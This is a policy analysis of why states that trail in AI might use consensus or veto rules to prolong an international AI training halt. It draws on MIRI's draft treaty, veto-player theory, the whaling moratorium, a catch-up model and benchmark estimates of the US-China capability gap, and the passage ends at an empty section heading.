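# Laggard states' incentives to prolong an international AI training halt

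## Training halts, consensus rules and the states that are behind

A training halt is an agreement between states that stops AI training above a stated limit. Researchers who propose one usually mean it to be temporary, to give them time to work out how to build more capable AI safely. If every member has to consent to ending the halt, a state whose AI is behind may have reasons to prolong it that have little to do with safety.

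Suppose a halt has been in force for three years, and a council of nine states can lift it only if none of them objects. The leader, the state whose developers had the most capable AI when the halt began, presents its evidence and says researchers have dealt with the danger. Seven members agree. The ninth, which was a year behind at the start and has since closed about half the gap, says the evidence is too thin, so the halt continues. The objecting state may be right about the evidence, may want another year to catch up, or may be holding out for an offer of chips. The other eight can't tell which from the vote alone.

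The ninth state is a laggard, which means only that its AI is behind the leader's and implies no blame. Nobody has seen a laggard behave this way over AI, because no training halt has ever been in force, so the evidence is indirect. Draft agreements show which states would hold a veto, and over what. Formal models can show when a state would gain by using its veto, under assumptions that may not hold. Governments also held comparable vetoes in earlier moratoria on other activities, though these concerned matters quite unlike AI.

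### What a halt would restrict

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to lead to human extinction, published a full draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. No member may train anything above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and are monitored, while smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that developers apply to an existing model.

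Developers had passed these limits well before the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The draft would allow existing models to stay in use but stop developers from training new ones with that much compute.

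A limit on FLOP is of little use unless inspectors can verify it, and under the draft they would do so by monitoring chips. Members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities monitored by a Coalition Technical Body. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025.) Smaller clusters can go unmonitored because they would take so long to reach the limits. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common for training, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban. New chips are easier to track than old ones because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that TSMC needs.

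For a run between the two thresholds, the developer would hand over its code, its data and a FLOP estimate. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run on site, and the technical body could pause it partway if its staff found something alarming. The draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, which get more out of the same number of operations, and more efficient chips, which perform those operations with less hardware, because both make dangerous AI easier to train. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as the safety work takes, potentially decades.

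### Ceiling halts and freeze halts

Halts differ in whether they let a laggard keep advancing. A ceiling halt forbids states from going beyond a fixed level but lets those below that level rise to it. A freeze halt holds every state at its current level, which preserves the gaps between them.

Suppose a leader's best model scores 100 on some agreed test and a laggard's scores 80. Under a ceiling halt at 100, the leader waits while the laggard trains. The laggard's catch-up time is the number of months it takes to close the 20-point gap. Each month of the halt benefits the laggard until it reaches 100, after which it gains nothing more in this way from further delay. Under a freeze halt, the scores stay at 100 and 80 however long the halt lasts, so the laggard cannot narrow the gap by blocking a restart.

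A laggard can still have reason to prolong a freeze halt. It can ask for something in return for agreeing to end the halt. And if it expects the leader to pull further ahead once training resumes, it may prefer staying 20 points behind for good to being 50 points behind in two years.

There is also a trade-off between getting a laggard to join a halt and getting the halt lifted. A ceiling halt is attractive for a laggard to sign and, for the same reason, to prolong. Under a freeze halt, a laggard has less to gain from delay but must agree at the outset to stay behind.

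Actual proposals can combine a freeze with a ceiling. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would apply equally to every state, but between the United States and China it would work much like a freeze halt, because developers in both countries have already trained models above it and could not train another. For a state whose developers have never reached the limit, it is a low ceiling. Better algorithms and data would also keep raising what a model of 10^24 FLOP can do. Although their agreement restricts research too, Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks.

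In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the forecast *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, which sets out its recommendation, Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China lead the way to an international deal in 2029. From 2030 developers may build AI up to the level of top human experts, and from 2035 a formal pause holds them there. Training restarts in 2040 and continues to superintelligence, which the group thinks would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Plan A is closer to a ceiling halt because it caps AI at a set level of capability rather than at each state's own starting point.

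### Consensus, unanimity, supermajority and default

People use the terms for voting rules loosely, but the differences matter when a single state wants to block a decision. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any member objects. Strict unanimity requires every member to vote in favour, so a state can block a decision by abstaining or staying away, without objecting. A supermajority is a fixed share above one half, commonly two thirds or three quarters. On the council of nine, unanimity requires nine votes in favour, a three-quarters majority requires seven, and a two-thirds majority requires six. Under either supermajority rule, the halt in the example would have ended by eight votes to one.

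A veto holder is a state whose objection alone blocks a decision. Consensus and unanimity rules make every member of the deciding body a veto holder, so it matters who sits on that body. In MIRI's draft, the deciding body is an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consensus and at first has only the United States and China as members. With two members, a majority rule would also require both to agree.

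The default, which is what stays in force if the council takes no decision, matters just as much. If a halt runs until the council lifts it, a state with a veto can prolong it by withholding consent. If the limits lapse on a set date unless the council renews them, a state with a veto that wants to resume training can end the halt on its own by blocking renewal.

### Which states are behind

China is the only near rival. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models and a supporter of tight export controls, also describes Chinese labs as not far behind, and attributes the remaining gap to a shortage of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. A state this close could plausibly reach a ceiling early in the halt. It would then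 be a serious competitor when training resumed, so the date of resumption would matter a great deal to it.

The middle powers have AI companies, money or a place in the chip supply chain, but no model near the frontier. Scher and colleagues thought the next closest actor after China would need a couple of years to reach it. Some of these states have more leverage than their own AI would give them. Scher and colleagues expect that the Executive Council might admit states with a specific hold over AI development, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, would be an obvious candidate. Under a consensus rule, a seat would give such a state a veto.

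Most states have no frontier developers and use models from elsewhere, increasingly from China. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models handle about two thirds of the Global South's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 states in July 2026, most of them in the Global South. A state that depends on foreign models can hardly expect to catch up, so it has little to gain by waiting, even under a ceiling halt. It could still trade its consent for chips or access to models, and it might well vote with the country that supplies them. This would matter if every signatory had a seat on the deciding body, because each of these states would then have a veto, but not if a council of two decided, because they would have no vote.

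### Where matters stand in late 2026

No training halt is in force, and the leaders of the two countries that any halt would need have both rejected even a slowdown. The pressure for a slowdown has come from inside the industry. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Frontier companies would give outside evaluators standing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. By that evening the heads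 of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

China's reaction to the idea bears directly on the difference between the two kinds of halt. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that the calls were seen there as an American attempt to keep a lead, much like the limits on chip exports. One professor at the University of Hong Kong pointed out that Amodei's letter arrived just as the gap was shrinking. Amodei's own text lends this reading some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which sounds like a freeze to a laggard. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American labs and policymakers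 who worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

Both governments answered on 14 September. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, therefore had modest results on AI. One of the eight items on the official Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), concerns AI. The two sides set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures, using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". None of the eight items limits training.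 Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. According to the accounts Yang collected, the channel was for the time being just an open line between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But they disagreed on wider rules, with Trump opposing global regulation that could constrain AI and Xi urging the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is not enough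 to infer that Xi would sign a halt.

Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their technological lead. The chip controls matter for a future halt because they slow China's efforts to catch up and because their removal is an obvious request for China to make.

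The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Amodei has moved a little closer to the idea of a halt. In early December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement could last.

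## How a consensus rule makes a temporary halt open-ended

To end a halt under a consensus rule, a member proposes raising or removing the training limit. Each veto holder then compares what it expects if training resumes on those terms with what it expects if the proposal fails. If the limit stays in place by default, a failed proposal prolongs the halt, and a better offer may follow. Any veto holder that prefers this outcome, for whatever reason, objects, and the halt continues. It ends only when all veto holders prefer resumption at the same time.

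A consensus rule can make a halt last a very long time even if no state wants it to be permanent. On a council of nine, one state might object to ending the halt this year because the evidence looks weak, and another might object next year because it wants chips, with each expecting to agree a year later.

Drafters can end up with a consensus rule without choosing one. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty either as its text provides or by the consent of all of them. If the text has no provision for ending the treaty, any party can veto the ordinary way of ending it. Finke also found no criteria for ending the whole treaty in the earlier agreements he reviewed on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment.

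### How vetoes add up

Suppose each state independently agrees to a restart with probability 0.9. The chance that all agree is 81% with two states, 39% with nine, and 12% with twenty. For twenty states to have the same 81% chance as two, each would have to be almost 99% likely to agree. If states voted once a year and each vote were independent of earlier ones, two states would need 1.2 votes on average to agree, and twenty would need about eight.

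Real votes are not independent. Governments that read and trust the same safety evidence will tend to accept or refuse together, which raises the chance of agreement towards its maximum of 90%. Rivalry lowers the chance, because a leader that wants to restart so it can pull ahead gives a laggard reason to refuse. Rivalry hardly matters with two states that each accept 90% of the time, because both will accept at least 80% of the time however their votes are related. With ten or more such states, the chance of agreement could fall to zero, because a different state could object each time.

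Votes are also not independent from year to year. A state that objects because it is behind may well still be behind at the next vote, so the average of eight votes is too optimistic when an objection has a lasting cause.

The number of vetoes is only a rough guide to how hard a decision is to change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, called veto holders "veto players" and argued that change becomes harder as their number grows and their positions move apart. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, added that a veto player whose position lies between those of the others makes no difference, because it will accept any change that they all accept.

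Suppose governments differ only in how much evidence of safety they want before a restart, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the United States wants 60 and China wants 80, the halt ends under a consensus rule when the evidence reaches 80. Adding seven states that want something between 60 and 80 doesn't change that, but adding a single state that wants 95 delays everyone's restart until the evidence reaches 95.

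A laggard that wants to catch up doesn't fit on this scale. It might accept the evidence at 60, as the Americans do, and still refuse to end the halt because it is too far behind in capability. Its position then lies outside the range of the other states' positions, so its veto counts in full even if its views on safety are moderate.

Tsebelis uses the European Community to show what removing vetoes can do. Its governments had long decided by unanimity in practice. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, let them decide many matters by qualified majority, and within five years they had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market. The new voting rule probably wasn't the only cause, since governments willing to give up their vetoes presumably wanted a single market quite badly.

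### What a refusal leaves in place

The worse off a state would be if it rejected an offer, the less generous the offer has to be. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked this out for local public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official proposes a budget, and voters can either accept it or get a fall-back amount set by law. Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 100 and the voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fall-back is zero, the voter will accept any budget up to 200. If the fall-back is 80, the voter will reject anything above 120, so the official can get less.

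Oregon later changed the fall-back for its school budgets, which let researchers test its effect. Before 1987 the fall-back was often zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back.

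A leader that proposes a restart is in a similar position to the Oregon officials, because the halt continues if its proposal fails. States that suffer under the halt will accept a restart on almost any terms. A laggard under a ceiling halt can keep training, which gives it something like Oregon's safety net, so it will accept only a generous offer. The comparison is loose, because Oregon's voters decided by majority and could not make counter-offers. A veto holder can make them, which should strengthen its position further.

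The fall-back also changes once an agreement is in force, as Scharpf (1988) argued in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, drawing on West German federalism and the European Community. Governments negotiating a first agreement remain free to act alone if talks fail, so they sign only if they expect the agreement to be better than that. Once a joint policy exists and members cannot easily leave, the policy stays in place if they fail to agree on a change. Under unanimity, they cannot abolish it while even one member still prefers it, however badly it suits new circumstances.

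One of his examples was the Community's agricultural policy, which kept farm prices far above world levels. Subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, and farmers produced surpluses that governments had to destroy or sell abroad at a loss. The members made some changes in 1984, when the money was running out. Raising more revenue also needed unanimous consent, so the two big net payers, Britain and West Germany, could withhold theirs.

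Unanimity does not always lead to deadlock. Scharpf thought that governments could overcome it if they treated the matter as a shared problem, and that a sense of common vulnerability helped them do so. If they confront one another instead, whoever wants to keep the status quo or extract concessions has the advantage, because the others need their agreement.

Governments would probably sign a training halt out of a shared fear of what AI might do. By the time they consider a restart, researchers will have given them reasons to be less afraid, and the fear that helped them agree will have weakened. Hard bargaining therefore seems more likely at the end of a halt than at the beginning.

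### Refusing a restart that a state would welcome

A veto holder may refuse to restart training even when it currently prefers training to the halt. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) modelled two players who repeatedly choose between two policies as circumstances change. The current policy stays unless both agree to switch, and each choice becomes the next default. In their example, fiscal conservatives may see the case for spending more in a recession, yet refuse because their opponents could later veto a return to lower spending.

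The same thing can happen with a halt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious government would gain 1 unit from a restart this year, and that there is an even chance that signs of danger appear next year. If they do, the government would lose 4 units from another year of training, and its less cautious partner would refuse to halt again. If they don't, the government would gain 1 more unit.

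For the cautious government, agreeing to restart training now is worth 1 + (½ × 1) − (½ × 4), or −½. Refusing gains it nothing this year, but the two governments can still agree to restart next year if all looks well, which is worth ½ × 1, or ½. It therefore refuses, and would consent only if this year's gain were above 2 units. If it could bring back the halt on its own, agreeing now would be worth 1½, and it would consent.

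Dziuda and Loeper show that players in this position vote against each other more often than they really disagree. The more often they deadlock, the longer any default lasts and the more it is worth defending, which makes further deadlock more likely. Requiring more consents makes the problem worse, both because more players have to agree and because each of them guards its preferred default more closely. Dziuda and Loeper therefore favour expiry dates and simple majorities. The published version, *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016), reports that under certain conditions even players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

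The model leaves out side payments, and governments that can offer each other chips or money might escape some of this deadlock. It also assumes that the players can reverse any choice by agreement. A restart that led to superintelligence might be impossible to reverse, which would make a cautious government more reluctant to restart than the model implies.

No player in this model is trying to catch up with another, so a veto is not necessarily an attempt to stall. By the same reasoning, a leader that expects a halt to be hard to lift may refuse to sign one it would otherwise accept.

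### What Articles III and XIV of MIRI's draft provide

Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains the consensus rule. If the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, cannot agree on a "proactive" decision, "the proposed changes are not adopted". The staff of the Coalition Technical Body can propose new training limits, but each Council member can veto their decisions.

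Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement, again by consensus. Other parties may send it recommendations, which it must consider but need not follow. The Council must hold a review conference every three years to assess whether the agreement is serving its purpose. If a conference ends without a result, all limits stay in force. Article XV makes the agreement's duration unlimited, though any party may withdraw.

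Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But they offer these conditions in their discussion of the plan and leave the details open. Neither Article III nor Article XIV requires an objecting member to show that any condition remains unmet. Under this text, either China or the United States could block a restart for ten years without giving a reason.

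A single member can also block stricter limits. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can change a limit at once, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A fixed limit becomes looser in practice as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If the draft's research restrictions failed to stop this, a run of 10^24 FLOP after three years could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, and a deadlocked Council could not lower the limit to compensate.

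Scher and colleagues regard the consensus requirement as a strength because it makes the halt resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. They also want the Council to have few members so that the agreement stays flexible. Their defence of consensus is fairly convincing for a Council of two, since a new American administration close to the AI industry could not raise the limits without China's consent. The protection is weaker if both governments face the same pressure, such as a recession, because they could then hastily agree to raise the limits.

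### Weighing wrongful delay against premature resumption

A council can restart training while it is still dangerous, or keep the halt after training has become safe. Giving more governments a veto makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Suppose each government votes honestly and, independently of the others, judges correctly 80% of the time whether a restart is safe.

| Veto holders | Chance of approving an unsafe restart | Chance of blocking a safe restart |
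|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 87% |
| 20 | practically zero | 99% |

The second veto provides most of the protection against an unsafe restart. Going from two veto holders to nine removes the remaining 4% risk, but it raises the chance of blocking a safe restart from 36% to 87%. This favors a small council like MIRI's over giving every signatory a veto. These figures assume that veto holders vote honestly. A laggard that objects regardless of the evidence would block every restart, safe or unsafe.

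On MIRI's view, an unsafe restart could end in human extinction, while a needless year of halt would mean losing a year of the benefits of better AI. If a restart has a 1% chance of catastrophe and waiting a year would remove that risk, waiting is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe is more than 100 times as bad as the delay. Extinction easily meets that test. But this argument holds only if the extra year makes a restart safer. It may not if researchers have already done the safety work and a laggard is using the year to train its own models.

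A state can also delay any number of times. Finke notes that an agreement with no condition for relaxing it may continue after the risks have been dealt with, and that even then an actor might spend resources to keep it in place.

A long halt also has dangers. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If a frustrated government abandons the agreement, training could restart with no agreed safeguards, which the veto was meant to prevent. A two-member consensus rule therefore looks easiest to defend in the early years, when there is little evidence on safety, and becomes harder to defend if one member keeps objecting as evidence builds up.

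### The whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling is an example of a temporary ban that stayed in place by default. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium. The International Whaling Commission, through which member governments regulate whaling, declined to adopt one. In 1982 it adopted a moratorium with no end date.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". It also commits the Commission, by 1990 at the latest, to assess the effects and "consider modification" of the ban. If the members did nothing after that review, the limits would stay at zero.

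Changing a whaling catch limit takes three quarters of the votes cast. The 1982 moratorium passed with 25 votes, one more than it needed, against 7, with five abstentions. Whaling states then needed the same majority to set any limit above zero, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes could keep the ban in place. That blocking power was enough to preserve the ban, though it is much weaker than a single state's veto.

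Governments voted for the whaling ban with different aims. The Commission's account, *The 'moratorium'*, mentions both scientific uncertainty, which made catch limits hard to agree on, and differing attitudes to whether whaling was acceptable at all. It adds that the ban's wording implied that better science might allow some whaling again. Better science could satisfy a government worried about whale numbers, but not one that objected to killing whales.

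The science did improve when the Commission's scientific committee developed the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating catch limits that allows for uncertainty about whale numbers. According to the Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the members accepted a draft specification of it in 1992. They did not adopt the procedure in 1993, and the committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. They accepted it in 1994, but no quotas followed, and the Commission's report for 1997–98 recorded that the zero limits had "remained unchanged".

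The Commission's *Annual Report 1999* (1999) explains that members had to finish work on several other matters, including a system of inspectors and observers, before it would consider any catch limit above zero. The inspection requirement was more than a pretext, since the Soviet Union had concealed huge illegal catches for decades. But it also meant that agreeing on how to calculate safe catches was not enough to reopen whaling. Even once the inspection rules were ready, a little over a quarter of the votes could still block quotas.

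In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but changing the catch limits would have required 49 of those 65 votes.

The Commission's regional bans have lasted in much the same way. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) records that a ban on commercial whaling in the Indian Ocean was due for review in 2002. The members agreed to continue it and did not discuss whether to set another review date. A similar ban in the Southern Ocean stayed in place after reviews completed in 2004 and 2016.

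The states that blocked whaling quotas were not trying to catch up with Norway or Japan. Australia and Britain, for example, had given up commercial whaling and had no fleets to rebuild, so delay gave them no commercial advantage. The case shows that a temporary ban can outlast its review date and the scientific work its members requested if the ban continues whenever members fail to agree. But it offers no evidence that a laggard would prolong a ban to catch up.

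The whaling states got around the ban in different ways. Under the convention, a government that objects to a new rule in time is not bound by it. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had not objected, and it left the convention on 30 June 1992. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan had objected too, but it withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure and stayed in the Commission for three more decades. The Commission's *Press Release* (2011) describes Japan's repeated requests for an interim quota to relieve hardship in four coastal whaling communities. In September 2018 the members voted 41 to 27 against its last proposal to resume commercial whaling, so by then even a simple majority rule would have kept the ban. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the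 next day.

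## How fast a lagging state catches up during a halt

A laggard, unlike the governments that blocked whaling quotas, could use the halt to get closer to the leader, and could do much of this without breaking the agreement. How close it gets depends on what the halt still permits and on how much of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows.

### What can change while everyone complies

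Under a ceiling halt, a laggard can keep training until its models match the leader's. Under either kind of halt, factories can keep making chips and builders can keep finishing data centres, unless the agreement restricts that too. For example, *Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026), projects that one of China's largest AI data centres will grow from the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 141,000 by early 2028.

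Methods also spread between developers. In background material for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project pointed out that developers read each other's papers and model documentation, learn from using each other's models, and hire each other's researchers. All of these remain possible after the leader stops training. What its staff learned before the halt can leak for years, and researchers whose best projects are on hold may be easier to hire away. Research limits like those in MIRI's draft would slow the flow of new methods, but a laggard could still learn the leader's existing ones.

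Under a freeze halt, none of this narrows the capability gap, because a laggard with more chips can run more copies of its existing models but can't train a better one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a halt of this kind between two countries. In the model, the speed at which the laggard could close the gap if it resumed training changes during the halt.

### Gan's catch-up equation

In Gan's model, a laggard makes progress in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed *a*. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the laggard therefore advances at *a* + *dG*. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed and reaches zero after

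catch-up time = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)

months. Here *G* is the gap on the day the leader stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio *dG*/*a* compares the two sources of progress on that day, so a ratio of 4 means that the laggard gets four times as much from the leader as from its own research.

Gan derived the equation for a leader that unilaterally stops training while its rival continues. It applies equally well to a ceiling halt, because the leader also stops while the laggard keeps training, at least until the laggard reaches the ceiling.

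Gan's main case is a laggard that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. In the earlier example, the leader is at 100 points and the laggard at 80. If the laggard was six months behind and keeping pace, it was gaining about 3.3 points a month, and at that speed it would close the 20-point gap after six months of the halt. For the catch-up to take twelve months instead, diffusion must have supplied about 80% of the laggard's speed at the start, or 2.7 points a month, and its own research only 0.7. That makes *d* about 13% a month.

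| Months into the halt | Gap in points | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The laggard gains about eight points in the first three months and only two and a half in the last three. Diffusion slows because the leader has stopped advancing, so the laggard has less left to copy as it catches up. A laggard 20 points behind can copy a great deal of finished work, but by the time it is one point behind, it has copied nearly all of it and depends on its own research to close the remaining gap.

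Diffusion is a simplification, since a laggard can get several different things from a leader. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation behaves much as diffusion does in the equation, because a model has less to learn from a better one as the gap between them narrows. Smuggled chips, however, speed up the laggard's own research and are just as useful when the gap is small.

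### How growing compute shortens the catch-up

Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months through a halt. In the model, doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, so the laggard's own research could run twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two.

Suppose a freeze halt lasts a year and the laggard then resumes training while the leader remains halted. The gap is still 20 points, but in Gan's full model the laggard closes it in 8.6 months instead of 12. After a two-year freeze, it does so in 5.7 months. In the simple equation, doubling *a* gives 8.2 months and quadrupling it gives 5.1, so faster research accounts for the shorter catch-up time. The share *d* stays the same throughout.

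These shorter times matter if members later turn a freeze halt into a ceiling halt, or if a laggard starts training in secret, the case that interests Gan. They matter less under a ceiling halt that allows training from the first day, because the laggard would have reached the ceiling by the end of the first twelve months.

The laggard's compute might not grow as assumed. An agreement could limit chip production, and companies that can't train larger models might order fewer chips. If the laggard's compute stayed constant, the catch-up time would not fall from year to year. The Horinger site is projected to grow by about three quarters in more than a year, far slower than a doubling every six months, though one site is weak evidence about a whole country.

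### How much depends on the inputs

Gan states that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what either country can do. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 80% share of diffusion is the value that makes the lag and the catch-up time consistent with each other, not a measurement, and the full model puts it at 81%. With the same twelve-month catch-up, the simple equation gives a share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

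It would therefore be a mistake to cite the model as evidence that China would need a year. What it does show is that the length of the lag alone doesn't settle the catch-up time. Gan also keeps the lag at six months and varies how the laggard keeps up, with these results for a laggard that starts at the beginning of the halt:

| Diffusion's share of the laggard's initial progress | Speed of its own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time in months |
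|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| none | 71% | 6.0 |
| none | 100% | 4.4 |

A lagging state that does most of its own research catches up sooner, because that research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Even if two lagging states are both six months behind on every test, one could take nearly three times as long as the other to catch up.

Policy can slow both sources of progress. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's labs, lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5.

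For a state much further behind, the equation probably underestimates the catch-up time. If the laggard in the example did a tenth as much research of its own, the equation would give a catch-up time of about 28 months. But a state with few AI developers and few chips could not absorb the leader's methods at the same rate, so *d* would be lower too. Most of the states that might one day hold a veto are in this position.

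### The measured gap in models

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two months to more than half a year, depending on the test and the date. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models released up to December 2025, every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

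A more recent measurement, using a different index, gives a smaller gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 3 December 2026, using the index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model of any kind, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

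The 93-day figure depends partly on when Raschka measured the lag. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. A measurement will always slightly understate China's lag if taken just after a Chinese release, and slightly overstate it if taken just before.

The choice of test makes a bigger difference. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, looked up the same Kimi model on Epoch's index, where it scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April. Kimi came out on 23 October, so it was six months behind at release on Epoch's index, compared with about two months on the other index.

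*How far behind are open models?* helps to explain such differences by comparing open and closed models from any country on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make their models look better than they are. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026.

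Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. A lead that small may still take months to close if progress on the test is slow.

These figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A halt would stop the leader at its best internal model, so if American labs hold back more than Chinese labs do, the gap at the start of a halt would be wider than in the published figures.

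The lag may also be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that it could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Washington and the American labs moved in November to cut off smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs for training. In the equation, losing the chips would lower *a*, and losing the outputs would lower *d*.

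Gan's six-month lag is well within the range of these measurements, but they all describe the gap while both sides are advancing. As tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, anyone planning a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be once the United States slowed down, and no benchmark measures that.

### The measured gap in compute

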